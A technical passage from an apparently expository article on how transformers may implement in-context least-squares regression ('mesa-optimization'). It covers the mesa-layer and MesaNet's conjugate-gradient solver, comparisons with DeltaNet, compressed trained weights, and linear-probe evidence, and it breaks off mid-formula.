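(The subscripts count pairs.) The key $s_1$ lies along the horizontal axis, so its update halves $R$ in that direction and leaves the vertical direction unchanged. After both updates, $R_2s_3=0.667\,s_3$. The dot products of this vector with the two keys are $-0.333$ and $0.333$, so the output is $-0.333\,s_2+0.333\,s_3=(-0.333,0)$, which matches the closed form.

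Training needs gradients as well as predictions. Backpropagation goes through the sequence from the end to the beginning, and it needs $R_t$ at every position. With keys of 128 coordinates and sequences of 2,048 tokens, storing all these matrices would take about 34 million numbers per head and sequence. Von Oswald and colleagues store only the last one, along with the keys and queries, and recover the others by running Sherman-Morrison in reverse:

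$$R_{t-1}=R_t+\frac{R_tk_tk_t^\top R_t}{1-k_t^\top R_tk_t} .$$

In the example, this step turns $R_2$ back into $R_1$. As the backward pass recovers each matrix, it accumulates the gradient of the loss with respect to that matrix and uses it to compute the gradients for the keys and queries. The gradient for $\lambda$ is the trace of the gradient with respect to $R_0$, since $\lambda$ enters the recursion only through $R_0$. The backward pass then needs similar time and memory to the forward pass. In exact arithmetic the denominator is always positive, but it comes close to zero when the penalty is weak and a key points in a new direction, so rounding errors could matter in that case.

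One can also derive the gradients without the recursion. The derivative of the regularized loss with respect to $\Phi$ is zero at the optimum, and if a key or a value changes slightly, it is also zero at the new optimum. From this condition, the implicit function theorem gives a formula for how the fitted map changes. For one row $\phi$ of the map, written as a column vector, and the corresponding coordinate $v_{t'}$ of an earlier value, the derivative is $\partial\hat\phi_t/\partial v_{t'}=R_tk_{t'}$. An earlier target therefore influences the fit more when few other keys lie in the direction of its own key.

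### Hebbian, delta and least-squares updates

Linear attention, too, can process a sequence one token at a time, by keeping a matrix $\Phi_t$ and adding $v_tk_t^\top$ to it at each step. This is a Hebbian rule, meaning it strengthens the association between a key and a value that occur together, even if the matrix already maps the key to the value. DeltaNet, which Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2021, computes the matrix's prediction for the new key and stores only the error. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) derives both rules and the mesa-layer from regression losses on the context. In the table, $\beta_t$ is a step size, and the last column gives the prediction in the rotation example for $\beta_t=1$ and, in the mesa-layer, $\lambda=100$.

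| Layer | Loss | Update of $\Phi_{t-1}$ | Prediction of $(-1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $-v_t^\top\Phi k_t$, latest pair | add $\beta_tv_tk_t^\top$ | $(-0.5,\,0)$ |
| DeltaNet | $\tfrac12\|v_t-\Phi k_t\|^2$, latest pair | add $\beta_t(v_t-\Phi_{t-1}k_t)k_t^\top$ | $(-0.625,\,-0.217)$ |
| Mesa-layer | regularized squared error, all pairs | add $(v_t-\Phi_{t-1}k_t)k_t^\top R_t$ | $(-0.980,\,0)$ |

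Linear attention and DeltaNet each update by taking a single gradient step on their own loss. DeltaNet predicts the same vector that the stacked causal layers of Ding and colleagues converge to, because for keys of length one and $\beta_t=1$ the delta rule is exactly the online gradient descent that Ding and colleagues found in the limit of infinite depth. It also has the same weakness, in that after the second pair it maps $s_2$ to $s_3$ without error but maps $s_1$ to $0.75\,s_2+0.5\,s_3$ instead of $s_2$.

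The mesa-layer's update differs from DeltaNet's by the factor $R_t$, which makes it a step of Newton's method, an optimization method that uses curvature as well as slope. $R_t$ depends on all the keys so far. When the penalty is weak and the keys are linearly independent, the direction $R_tk_t$ is almost orthogonal to the earlier keys, so the layer can fit a new pair almost without changing its fit to the earlier ones. DeltaNet doesn't keep track of where the earlier keys lie, so it generally has to process the same pairs several times before it fits them all.

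The mesa-layer's advantage comes from optimizing over the whole context, not just from solving a problem exactly at each step. It can do this with a fixed amount of memory because a quadratic loss depends on the data only through the summary statistics. Longhorn, a recurrent layer from 2025, also minimizes a quadratic loss exactly, but its loss covers only the latest pair, plus a penalty for moving away from the previous matrix. The result is a variant of DeltaNet with a particular step size. Atlas, also from 2025, optimizes over a sliding window of recent tokens and allows the fitted model to be nonlinear, in which case the data can't be compressed into such statistics.

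### The 2025 redesign

One drawback of recursive least squares in a large network is that it must process the sequence in order, because $R_t$ depends on $R_{t-1}$. The chips used for training are fast mainly at large matrix products that cover many positions at once. In a language model with about 400 million parameters, the sequential mesa-layer was already an order of magnitude slower to train than the alternatives.

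The other drawback concerns forgetting. Recurrent language models usually multiply their memory by a gate $\gamma_t$ between 0 and 1 at each step, so that old material fades. The 2023 layer has a version with such gates, in which the recursion becomes

$$R_t=\frac1{\gamma_t}\Big(R_{t-1}-\frac{R_{t-1}k_tk_t^\top R_{t-1}}{\gamma_t+k_t^\top R_{t-1}k_t}\Big).$$

In a direction that no new key covers, $R$ grows by a factor of $1/\gamma_t$ per step. With $\gamma_t=0.9$, it is about 38,000 times larger after 100 tokens. The penalty enters only through $R_0$, so it decays along with the data and stops keeping the inverse bounded when there is least data to determine the fit.

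Von Oswald and colleagues gave up the recursion for the inverse in *MesaNet*. Their layer keeps the two summary statistics themselves:

$$G_t=\gamma_tG_{t-1}+\beta_tv_tk_t^\top,\qquad H_t=\gamma_tH_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tk_t^\top .$$

Here $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1, is an input gate that controls how much the new pair counts. The network computes both gates from the current token. The output is

$$G_tq_t^*,\qquad\text{where } q_t^* \text{ solves } (H_t+\Lambda)\,q_t^*=q_t .$$

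The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds learned penalties and replaces $I/\lambda$, so a large $\Lambda$ now means a strong penalty. The layer applies forgetting to $H_t$ first and then adds $\Lambda$ at full strength at every position, so the system stays solvable however fast $H_t$ fades.

To solve the system, the layer runs the conjugate gradient method. This method starts from a guess $x$ and computes the residual $r=q_t-(H_t+\Lambda)x$, which also serves as its initial search direction $p$. Each iteration then does the following:

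$$\alpha=\frac{r^\top r}{p^\top(H_t+\Lambda)p},\qquad x\leftarrow x+\alpha p,\qquad r'=r-\alpha(H_t+\Lambda)p,\qquad p\leftarrow r'+\frac{r'^\top r'}{r^\top r}\,p .$$

Afterwards $r'$ becomes the new $r$. The last formula chooses each direction so that a step along it does not undo the progress along the others. In exact arithmetic, the method therefore finishes in at most $n_a$ iterations. In the rotation example with a penalty of 1, it needs one iteration when started at zero, because $s_3$ is an eigenvector. Unlike a stack of attention layers with fixed coefficients, conjugate gradients computes $\alpha$ from the system it is solving. Its guaranteed rate is at least as good as Chebyshev's, and it does not need to know the eigenvalues in advance.

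The expensive part of an iteration is the product

$$H_tp=\sum_{i\le t}\zeta_{ti}\,k_i\,(k_i^\top p),$$

where $\zeta_{ti}$ is the product of the forget gates after position $i$, and the keys have absorbed the input gates. This is linear attention with keys in the place of values and $p$ as the query, the same operation that the preconditioning layers of Proposition 2 perform. Fast parallel code for it already existed. It splits the sequence into chunks, stores $H$ only at the chunk boundaries, and uses matrix products to add the contributions from inside each chunk for all of its positions together. All positions can thus run their conjugate gradient iterations side by side, and the layer never has to form most of the matrices $H_t$.

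In the backward pass, the gradient for the query is $(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}G_t^\top e_t$, where $e_t$ is the gradient arriving at the layer's output. Computing it takes one more run of the same solver. The remaining gradients again have the form of linear attention. These formulas assume that the forward pass solved its system accurately. If the solver stops early, they don't give the exact gradients of the computation the layer performed, which von Oswald and colleagues consider a shortcoming.

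One forward pass in training solves millions of such systems, and the layer uses several measures to keep them well conditioned. It scales keys and queries to length one and keeps every entry of $\Lambda$ above 0.25. Stretches of repeated blank tokens, common in computer code, repeatedly add the same matrix $k k^\top$ to $H_t$, which caused instability when $\gamma_t$ was close to 1. The layer therefore caps $\gamma_t$ at 0.9975 when the input gate is fully open, which limits the total from one endlessly repeated key to 400. The solver works in 32-bit arithmetic, while the rest of the network uses 16-bit.

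With $k$ iterations, the mesa-layer needs roughly $k$ times the arithmetic of a gated linear attention layer, and the main experiments use $k=30$. It also stores two matrices per head instead of one, but this adds less than 1% to a model's total memory. The arithmetic of softmax attention grows with the context, so the mesa-layer eventually needs less. With 30 iterations and 128-dimensional keys, the two break even at around 4,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors. During text generation, moving data often takes longer than arithmetic, which hides part of the extra computation time. The solver can also stop once the residual is small enough, and with a suitable tolerance a trained model needed only about nine iterations on average. For heads that hardly forget, von Oswald and colleagues suggest training with conjugate gradients and then switching back to the Sherman-Morrison recursion, which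 requires less computation.

### When an exact solution gives a wrong prediction

The mesa-layer finds the best map from its keys to its values. Whether that map predicts the sequence depends on what the keys, values and queries contain. Suppose each token holds one raw observation from the rotation example, without token binding, and the layer uses each observation as both key and value. The layer then fits a map from $s_{t'}$ to $s_{t'}$. With $\lambda=100$ it finds $0.993\,I$, which has almost no error on its training pairs. Its prediction for $s_4$ is $(-0.497,0.860)$, which means it expects the state to barely change.

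Other choices of $W_k$ and $W_v$ don't help. With an invertible $W_k$, a weak penalty and enough observations, the layer's solution is always approximately $W_vW_k^{-1}$, which is the same for every sequence and so contains no information about the rotation. Token binding has to come first, so the hybrid softmax-mesa models of von Oswald and colleagues begin with a softmax attention layer. MesaNet instead uses a short convolution that mixes each key with those of the three preceding tokens. With the right coefficients, it can pair the previous token's key with the current token's value.

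Under partial observation or nonlinear dynamics, the right inputs are harder to prepare. Even with the right inputs, a head's fixed-size linear map has limited capacity. Keys with $n_a$ coordinates can point in at most $n_a$ mutually orthogonal directions, so the head cannot in general recall more than $n_a$ unrelated associations without error, however well it solves its regression.

In a network with mesa-layers, training determines the regression problem's inputs, targets, test input and penalty strength, while the designers supply the method for solving it. An ordinary transformer has no built-in solver, so training would have to produce both the problem and the method.

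## The weights that training finds

Proposition 1 gives the form that the products $W_k^\top W_q$ and $PW_v$ take if a linear attention layer performs a gradient step. To look for this form in trained weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained networks made only of linear attention layers on fully observed linear systems. They supplied tokens that already held both observations of each pair, so the networks did not need to perform token binding.

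With one layer, the trained weights closely match Proposition 1. The products of the weight matrices consist mainly of scaled identity blocks in the predicted places, and the test loss converges to that of one gradient step with the best learning rate. A gradient step with a learned starting map $\Phi_0$ and a learned step size fits the layer's outputs perfectly. Training has therefore found a starting point and a step size that suit the whole family of sequences, which model-agnostic meta-learning, a 2017 method by Chelsea Finn and colleagues, does by design. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute a faint extra pattern in the weights to a slightly modified in-context objective.

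### Compressing a six-layer network

The six-layer network has four heads per layer and tokens with 40 coordinates. The coordinates form four slots of ten. One slot is left empty for the prediction, two hold copies of the current observation, and one holds the previous observation. Each weight product is therefore a four-by-four grid of ten-by-ten blocks. After training, many of the blocks in every layer are close to zero, and the rest are roughly multiples of the identity matrix.

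Von Oswald and colleagues used this pattern to write down a smaller algorithm, CompressedAlg-6. They averaged the diagonal entries of a block, replaced the block with an identity matrix times that average, and set everything else to zero. This reduces the two products of one head from 3,200 entries to 16 numbers, and the whole network from 76,800 to 384. The trained network's test loss converges to the loss of this compressed algorithm.

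They then trained the network again from the same initial weights. During this run they repeatedly averaged its weight products with those of the compressed algorithm and measured the test loss of the result. They averaged the products because many different pairs of $W_k$ and $W_q$ have the same product. Over five random seeds, the averaged network ended up almost as good as the trained one. Averaging two unrelated networks usually gives a bad network even if both are good, so this is decent evidence that the trained network and its compressed version work the same way.

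It is weaker evidence about what that way is. In the earlier regression experiments, the weights in the average came from an algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues had designed beforehand, and with five layers the averaging increased the loss. Here the compressed weights come from the network itself, and the retrained network starts from the same initial weights. The near-lossless average shows that the entries outside the pattern hardly matter. Testing Proposition 2 in this way would require taking the 16 numbers from the proposition itself.

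### Why a short description does not identify the algorithm

Much of the compression probably comes from a symmetry of the data. Applying the same rotation to every observation in a sequence gives another equally likely sequence, because the starting state, the matrix $W$ and the noise have no preferred direction. A network suited to such data should treat all directions alike. Scaled identity blocks are the natural way to do this, because multiples of the identity are the only ten-by-ten matrices that commute with every rotation. We should therefore expect these blocks whether or not the network solves a least-squares problem.

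For example, the causal stack of Ding and colleagues and the stack in Proposition 2 both consist of scaled identity blocks and compress equally well, but they give different predictions. The stacks differ in which blocks are nonzero and how large the numbers are.

The algorithm is hard to infer from 384 numbers. The output of one linear attention layer is a cubic polynomial in its input, so six layers can produce terms of degree up to $3^6=729$. Von Oswald and colleagues also clipped the activations to the range from −4 to 4 after each layer to keep training stable, a step that neither proposition includes. At this depth, Proposition 2 with Chebyshev iteration has only about a dozen free coefficients, so the compressed algorithm could do much that the construction does not. Von Oswald and colleagues concede that the compressed expression is difficult to interpret as mesa-optimization or to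 connect exactly to Proposition 2, and for deep networks they use linear probes instead.

### What the numbers can do: noisy regression

A similar compression is easier to interpret in a simpler setting. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, von Oswald, Sandler et al., 2024) returns to regression prompts, in which all examples can attend to one another. Each prompt has 20 examples with ten-dimensional inputs and targets $y_i=w^\top x_i+\text{noise}$. The noise level is constant within a prompt but varies between prompts. If the noise variance $\sigma^2$ were given, the best method would be ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$, but the network has to infer the noise level from the examples.

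A linear transformer provably maintains a linear model of its context at every layer. After any number of layers, the target slot of example $i$ contains $a\,y_i-w^\top x_i$, and the query's slot contains $-w^\top x$, where $a$ and $w$ depend on the prompt but not on $i$. This theorem holds for all weights, including random ones, so the implicit linear model is a property of the architecture and is not evidence that training has produced a learning algorithm.

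Training matters for how $w$ changes from layer to layer. When the weight matrices are diagonal and treat all input coordinates alike, four numbers describe an entire layer, regardless of how many heads it has:

| Number | Information flow | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $\omega_{yx}$ | inputs to targets | takes a gradient step on the squared error |
| $\omega_{xx}$ | inputs to inputs | preconditions the problem |
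| $\omega_{yy}$ | targets to targets | multiplies the targets and the prediction by $1+\omega_{yy}\sum_i y_i^2$ |
| $\omega_{xy}$ | targets to inputs | adapts the size of later steps to the noise |

Plain gradient descent needs only $\omega_{yx}$, and GD++ adds $\omega_{xx}$. A negative $\omega_{yy}$ shrinks the prediction more when the targets are large, and noise makes them larger. Ridge regression also shrinks its predictions when there is noise, by a factor of roughly $n/(n+\sigma^2)$ for $n$ examples. To show what $\omega_{xy}$ does, Vladymyrov and colleagues work through a simplified pair of layers, in which the later layer takes a gradient step of size

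$$-\omega_{yx}\Big(1+\omega_{xy}\sum_i r_i^2\Big),$$

where $r_i$ is what the ordinary least-squares fit leaves unexplained in example $i$. If both numbers are negative, noisier prompts get smaller steps, which has much the same effect as stopping gradient descent early. The full update also carries an auxiliary vector from one layer to the next, similar to momentum, though with matrices where ordinary momentum has single coefficients.

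Even without these additions, GD++ is much faster than gradient descent. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that with suitable coefficients it reaches error $\epsilon$ in a number of layers on the order of $\log\kappa+\log\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number. It does this by changing the inputs. Suppose $\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ has eigenvalues 100 and 1. A layer that multiplies every input by $I-\tfrac{1}{300}\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ lowers the condition number from 100 to about 45, and two more such layers, with suitably larger coefficients, lower it to 20 and then 9. Convergence this fast is typical of Newton's method. It may explain why transformers in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) matched the convergence rate of an iterative Newton method on noisy regression and were exponentially faster than gradient descent.

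This speed does not carry over directly to autoregressive models. Under a causal mask, each earlier token would transform its input with a matrix computed from its own shorter context, so later tokens would receive inputs transformed by different matrices. This is the same kind of bias that Ding and colleagues found for residuals. Proposition 2 avoids it, but convergence is slower.

Vladymyrov and colleagues trained networks of one to seven layers and compared them with exact ridge regression, choosing the ridge penalty in several ways. When noise levels were drawn uniformly from a range, networks with five or more layers matched or beat ridge regression with a tuned estimate of each prompt's noise. Networks restricted to GD++ did about as well as ridge regression with one penalty for all prompts, and more layers didn't help. An explicit method that used gradient descent to estimate both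 the noise and the solution needed about 100 iterations to match its exact counterpart.

The trained networks appear to run an optimization algorithm, but "gradient descent on a least-squares loss" is an incomplete description of it. Setting $\omega_{yy}$ and $\omega_{xy}$ to zero gives GD++, while nonzero values give an algorithm that adapts to noise. In both cases the weights are diagonal and easy to compress.

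Good performance did not show which algorithm a network had learned. When the noise level in training was always 1 or 3, networks with unrestricted weights had lower error than diagonal ones at those two levels and higher error at levels absent from training. With uniformly distributed noise, the two kinds performed about equally, but Vladymyrov and colleagues suspect that they learned different algorithms. The unrestricted weights are mostly diagonal, but they may also contain a low-rank part that the four numbers do not describe.

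### One causal layer under gradient flow

Inspecting weights shows where particular training runs ended. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines when training must end at those weights. It analyzes a single linear attention layer with a causal mask, assuming training by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the expected next-element loss.

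Their sequences follow $x_{t+1}=Wx_t$ without noise, where $W$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are random complex numbers of absolute value one. Each coordinate therefore rotates in the complex plane at its own speed. Every real orthogonal matrix takes this form in a suitable complex basis. Using the same basis for every sequence makes the problem easier than in the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, where the basis changes from sequence to sequence.

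The condition on the data concerns the starting vector $x_1$. Any product of powers of up to four different coordinates of $x_1$ must have expected value zero if at least one of those coordinates is raised to the first power. Certain fourth- and sixth-order moments must also be finite and the same for every coordinate. Independent, identically distributed coordinates with mean zero and finite moments, such as those of a standard Gaussian vector, meet the condition.

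Under this condition, the weights that affect the prediction converge to the pattern of Proposition 1. The layer takes one gradient step from a starting map of zero, with step size $\tilde a\tilde b/(t-1)$, where $\tilde a$ and $\tilde b$ are the scales of the two identity blocks. For long training sequences,

$$\tilde a\tilde b\;\to\;\frac{\mathbb E[x_{1,j}^4]}{\mathbb E[x_{1,j}^6]} .$$

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the initial weights already have the pattern of Proposition 1, with two identity blocks of arbitrary size and zeros in all the other relevant places. The condition on the data ensures that the gradients for all other entries stay at zero, so training adjusts only two numbers. The proof therefore shows that training preserves the pattern and finds a particular step size, but not that training produces the pattern from a random start. Zheng and colleagues tried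 random initial weights in simulations with five-dimensional data. The trained blocks were still diagonal, but the step size differed between coordinates.

A layer that has converged to a gradient step can still predict poorly. Multiplying by $W$ leaves the absolute value of each coordinate unchanged. Over a long context the cross terms between coordinates average out, and the layer's prediction for coordinate $j$ approaches the correct value times $\tilde a\tilde b\,x_{1,j}^2$. No single step size $\tilde a\tilde b$ makes this factor equal to one for every starting vector. For a Gaussian start with variance $\sigma^2$, the fourth and sixth moments are $3\sigma^4$ and $15\sigma^6$, so $\tilde a\tilde b=1/(5\sigma^2)$. Since the average of $x_{1,j}^2$ is $\sigma^2$, the prediction is on average one fifth of the correct value, and a longer context does not correct this. The step size is this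 small because training minimizes squared error, which gives the largest coordinates the most weight.

Recovering the true dynamics therefore requires a further condition. In the limit of long contexts, multiplying the current state by

$$\tilde a\tilde b\,\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}x_ix_i^*$$

must leave it unchanged, where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. Given the first condition, Zheng and colleagues prove that this one is both necessary and sufficient. Common distributions such as the Gaussian fail it. Their example of a distribution that passes has starting vectors with a single nonzero coordinate, equal to $c$ or $-c$. A step size of $1/c^2$ is then right for every sequence. In other words, one gradient step is enough when the problem is so well-conditioned that there is nothing for a preconditioner to correct.

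Zheng and colleagues also examine a case that violates the first condition, in which every sequence starts from the vector of all ones. The setting comes from *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (Sander and colleagues, 2024), which showed that if all the weight matrices are diagonal, the weights with the lowest loss implement the gradient step of Proposition 1. Sander and colleagues did not analyze whether training reaches those weights. Zheng and colleagues prove that it does if the off-diagonal entries of the two relevant blocks are held fixed during training.

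The one-layer result fails without that restriction on the data distribution. The gradient for some off-diagonal entries is not zero at the pattern of Proposition 1, so training cannot converge to it, and the trained layer does not perform plain gradient descent on the least-squares loss. In simulations, the two blocks became dense matrices with strong diagonals. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as roughly a preconditioned gradient step and conjecture that the same holds more generally.

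### Several layers without a causal mask

Preconditioning also appears in the proofs by Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, who study noiseless regression prompts without a causal mask. For one layer, they characterize a global minimum of the training loss. If the inputs are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ and the regression vectors are standard Gaussian, the best layer takes one gradient step with a preconditioner that shares the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. In the direction with variance $\lambda_i$, the preconditioner multiplies by

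$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. With many examples this is close to $1/\lambda_i$, so the preconditioner approaches $\Sigma^{-1}$. With few examples, the sum in the denominator acts like the penalty in ridge regression.

This preconditioner is part of the trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt. The layers in Proposition 2 instead compute a preconditioner from the observations in the current context. The difference matters for von Oswald and colleagues' sequences because the observations cover the space unevenly, in a different way in each sequence, and no fixed matrix can correct for that.

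The results are weaker for transformers with several layers. Ahn and colleagues set most blocks of the weight products to zero in advance, so each layer must take a gradient step with some preconditioner $A_\ell$. They prove that the training loss has a gradient of zero, or arbitrarily close to zero, at some weights with $A_\ell$ proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$. When they also allow each layer to transform the inputs, they find such points for an algorithm that becomes GD++ when $\Sigma$ is the identity. Both results assume that the regression vectors have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$.

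At a critical point the gradient is zero, so gradient descent that lands exactly on one stays there. But a critical point need not be a minimum, and training need not come near one. Ahn and colleagues prove that the loss can have more than one critical point, and they leave open whether the others correspond to similar algorithms. Their experiments are encouraging. In three-layer networks with five-dimensional inputs, the loss fell almost to zero while the matrices $A_\ell$ approached multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$. In the networks that could also transform their inputs, the step sizes grew from layer to layer, which makes sense if the problem becomes better conditioned with each layer. But Ahn and colleagues kept the zero blocks at zero during training, so these networks could not learn an algorithm outside the assumed family.

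### The gap between the proofs and the claim

Von Oswald and colleagues make their claim about networks with up to seven softmax attention layers, MLPs and normalization. These networks receive raw observations and have to bind the tokens themselves. The proofs about training with a causal mask cover one linear layer. The proofs for several layers drop the mask, restrict the weights and locate critical points. Combining these proofs doesn't prove the deep causal case, because the mask changes which multi-layer algorithms work at all.

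Work from 2025 only partly closes the gap. The paper on linear dynamical systems from the section on weight constructions proves nothing about training. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers and Its Application* (2025) does address training, but its task is again in-context regression on Gaussian inputs rather than the prediction of a sequence in which each observation depends on the last. Zheng and colleagues likewise say it is unclear whether their results hold for more complex models.

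Von Oswald and colleagues show that weight products from a seven-layer softmax transformer trained on raw observations also have diagonal structure. But the symmetry of the data would favour such structure here too, and the compressed algorithm and the averaging test apply only to the linear networks. The full transformers' weights are therefore compatible with a least-squares solver, but evidence that the transformers contain one must come from their activations and behaviour.

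## What the activations of trained layers contain

The seven-layer softmax transformer of von Oswald and colleagues receives one ten-dimensional observation per token and keeps a 40-dimensional vector at each position. This vector can hold four observations, or one pair of observations and some intermediate results. The hypothesis requires the first layer to perform token binding, so that is the first thing to check.

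### Token binding in the first layer

The attention weights of the first layer, averaged over 2,048 sequences, are high for the current and previous tokens and close to zero for all others. Attention weights cannot be negative, so an average near zero means that hardly any sequence had much weight there. The pattern therefore depends on position, not content. In the first layer, von Oswald and colleagues append a positional encoding to every key and query, so a head can easily match position $t$ with position $t-1$ whatever the observations are.

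They also fitted linear probes to the first layer's output at position 50, one for each earlier observation. The probe for observation 49 is almost perfect, and the error rises quickly for observations further back. The first layer must have copied $s_{49}$, because a linear probe could not recover it from $s_{50}$ alone. A probe uses the same coefficients for all sequences, and for every sequence there is an equally likely one with $-W$ in place of $W$. Given only $s_{50}$, the previous observation is therefore as likely to be some vector $v$ as $-v$, so the best linear guess is zero.

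Over the course of training, von Oswald and colleagues also measured the size of the gradient of the first layer's output at position $t$ with respect to individual observations, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in each one. In the trained network, the output is sensitive to $s_t$ and $s_{t-1}$. They found similar results for the hybrid softmax-mesa model, but binding was weaker and less clear in a network with two mesa-layers and no softmax attention. This makes sense because softmax attention is good at copying a single token.

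The same copying step is the first half of an induction head, a two-layer circuit that Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied in language models in 2022. They found that its appearance during training correlates strongly with improvements in in-context learning. Its second layer matches the current token with similar earlier ones and copies what came after them, so it offers an alternative to least squares as an explanation of the later layers. Von Oswald and colleagues reinterpret the copying step as building a training set for least squares. Both explanations involve the pairs this step creates, so evidence of token binding doesn't favour either one.

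### Longer windows under partial observation

When observations have five dimensions and the hidden state has 15, a linear predictor needs at least three observations at a time, so the first layer should copy more than one earlier observation. Probes of networks trained on this task show that it does. At position 50, they recover observations 46 to 49 with low error, which makes a window of five with the current observation. The theory predicted that the window would grow, but not that it would be five.

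Storing five observations in full takes 25 coordinates. Von Oswald and colleagues trained networks with embeddings of 5 to 80 coordinates, so the narrower ones had to compress the past. Earlier observations became easier to decode as the embeddings grew. Under Gaussian noise, a linear predictor suffices for any fixed linear encoding of the past, not only for one that stores the last $k$ observations in full. The best encoding of a given size may mix parts of many observations rather than store a few in full. A probe for individual observations would do badly on such an encoding even if it suited the task better, so weak probe results in narrow networks are only weak evidence against the account.

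### Features for nonlinear dynamics

In the nonlinear task, the sequences follow $s_{t+1}=Wf(s_t)+\varepsilon_t$, so least squares needs $f(s_t)$ as its input instead of $s_t$. Unlike $W$, the small neural network $f$ is the same for every sequence, so training can store it in the transformer's weights.

Von Oswald and colleagues probed the outputs of the MLP layers for $f(s_t)$. The probes improved over the course of training, particularly in the early MLP layers, and could recover the features of both the current and the previous observation. Von Oswald and colleagues conclude that early layers compute the features and that a binding step follows. These steps may not happen strictly in that order. The first layer's output is already sensitive to neighbouring observations in this task, and a network could also copy the raw observation first and then apply $f$ to both copies, which would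 give the later layers the same pairs.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, found a similar division between early and late layers. Each of their prompts applies a new linear function to the features computed by a fixed network. They studied regression prompts and sequences in which the next element depends on the last few. For regression with a feature network of $L$ layers, they constructed a transformer whose first $L+2$ layers compute the features of each input and copy them into the token that holds its target. The remaining layers perform ridge regression at every position. Using probes, they also found features and copying in the lower layers of trained transformers.

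They then fed new linear problems directly into the upper layers through a trainable embedding layer, and the predictions were nearly optimal. This "pasting" experiment is better evidence than a probe because it tests what the upper layers can do and not just what they contain. But the embedding layer may have done part of the computation, and a nearly optimal error does not show which algorithm the layers use.

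Attention layers can also build features themselves, without MLPs. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, constructed a transformer by hand in which early attention layers multiply entries of the prompt to produce the powers $x, x^2, x^3$ and so on. A variant produces splines, which are piecewise polynomials. A final linear attention layer then outputs

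$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\varphi(x_i)^\top\Big)\Sigma^{-1}\varphi(x),$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the vector of features and $\Sigma$ is the average of $\varphi(x)\varphi(x)^\top$ over the input distribution. This is one gradient step with a fixed preconditioner, like the one that Ahn and colleagues found to be optimal for a single layer, and it approaches the least-squares fit only as the number of examples grows. Both this design and Proposition 2 build the inputs early and solve the regression late, so evidence for this division does not settle how the later layers solve it.

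### Probes for the next observation and the preconditioned input

To study the later layers, von Oswald and colleagues probed for the next observation, $s_{t+1}$, and the preconditioned input, $A_t^{-1}s_t$. If the network approaches its prediction gradually, $s_{t+1}$ should become easier to decode with each layer. The stack in Proposition 2 builds up $A_t^{-1}s_t$ before its final gradient step.

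The probes are separate linear regressions for every layer and position, each fitted on a batch of sequences. For the preconditioned input, the target is an approximation computed with six steps of Chebyshev iteration. Proposition 2 would leave a seven-layer network with at most six layers for preconditioning, so the target resembles what such a network could compute. However, it can differ considerably from what the true inverse would give. If $A_t$ has a condition number of 100, six steps with the best constants for its range of eigenvalues guarantee only that the error falls to about 55% of its initial size. A network that computed the inverse more accurately could therefore score worse on this probe.

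Both probes improved with depth and context length in the six-layer linear network, which received ready-made pairs, and in the seven-layer softmax transformer, which received raw observations. Von Oswald and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two harder tasks, replacing $s_t$ in the preconditioned input with a window of five observations or with the nonlinear features $f(s_t)$. Both probes again improved gradually over the layers.

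The improvement with depth is more informative than the improvement with context length. Any predictor that learns in context should predict the next observation better with more data. The preconditioned input, $A_t^{-1}s_t$, shrinks as the context grows because the eigenvalues of $A_t$ increase. The probe's squared error can therefore fall even if the decoding gets no better, unless the error is divided by the size of the target. Comparing layers at the same position avoids this problem because every layer then has the same target.

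Even so, a probe can partly predict the preconditioned input from the raw observation, because the two are correlated. If $A_t$ is a multiple of the identity, they are proportional. In the 60-degree rotation example, the preconditioned input is $2s_3$, so a probe could read it from $s_3$ before any layer had done any preconditioning. The evidence for preconditioning is therefore how much probe accuracy improves on this baseline in later layers.

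### Solving and preconditioning at the same time

The construction in Proposition 2 preconditions the input before making a prediction, so its prediction slot stays empty until the final layer. A linear probe also can't read the next observation from the partly preconditioned input.

Replacing $W$ with $-W$ in the rotation example shows why. The sequence becomes $(1,0)$, $(-0.5,-0.866)$, $(-0.5,0.866)$, $(1,0)$. The current observation $s_3$ is unchanged, and so is $A_3$, because changing the sign of an observation does not change its product with itself. The preconditioned input is therefore unchanged at every stage of the iteration. But the next observation is $(1,0)$ instead of $(-1,0)$. Both sequences are equally likely, so no linear readout of $s_3$ and its preconditioned versions can do better than guessing zero. The stored copy of the previous observation helps, but with ten dimensions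 and a uniformly random $W$ it explains only about 1% of the variance.

Taken literally, Proposition 2 predicts that the probe for the next observation stays almost flat until the last layer and then improves suddenly. In the trained networks, it improves gradually, together with the probe for the preconditioned input. Von Oswald and colleagues conclude that training found a "hybrid algorithm", which lowers the in-context objective layer by layer while also improving the problem's conditioning.

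A small change to Proposition 2 gives an algorithm with gradual predictions. Let one slot, $r$, start at $s_t$ and let the prediction slot, $p$, start at zero. With $B=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}s_{t'+1}s_{t'}^\top$ as before, each layer computes

$$p\leftarrow p+\alpha Br,\qquad r\leftarrow r-\alpha A_tr,$$

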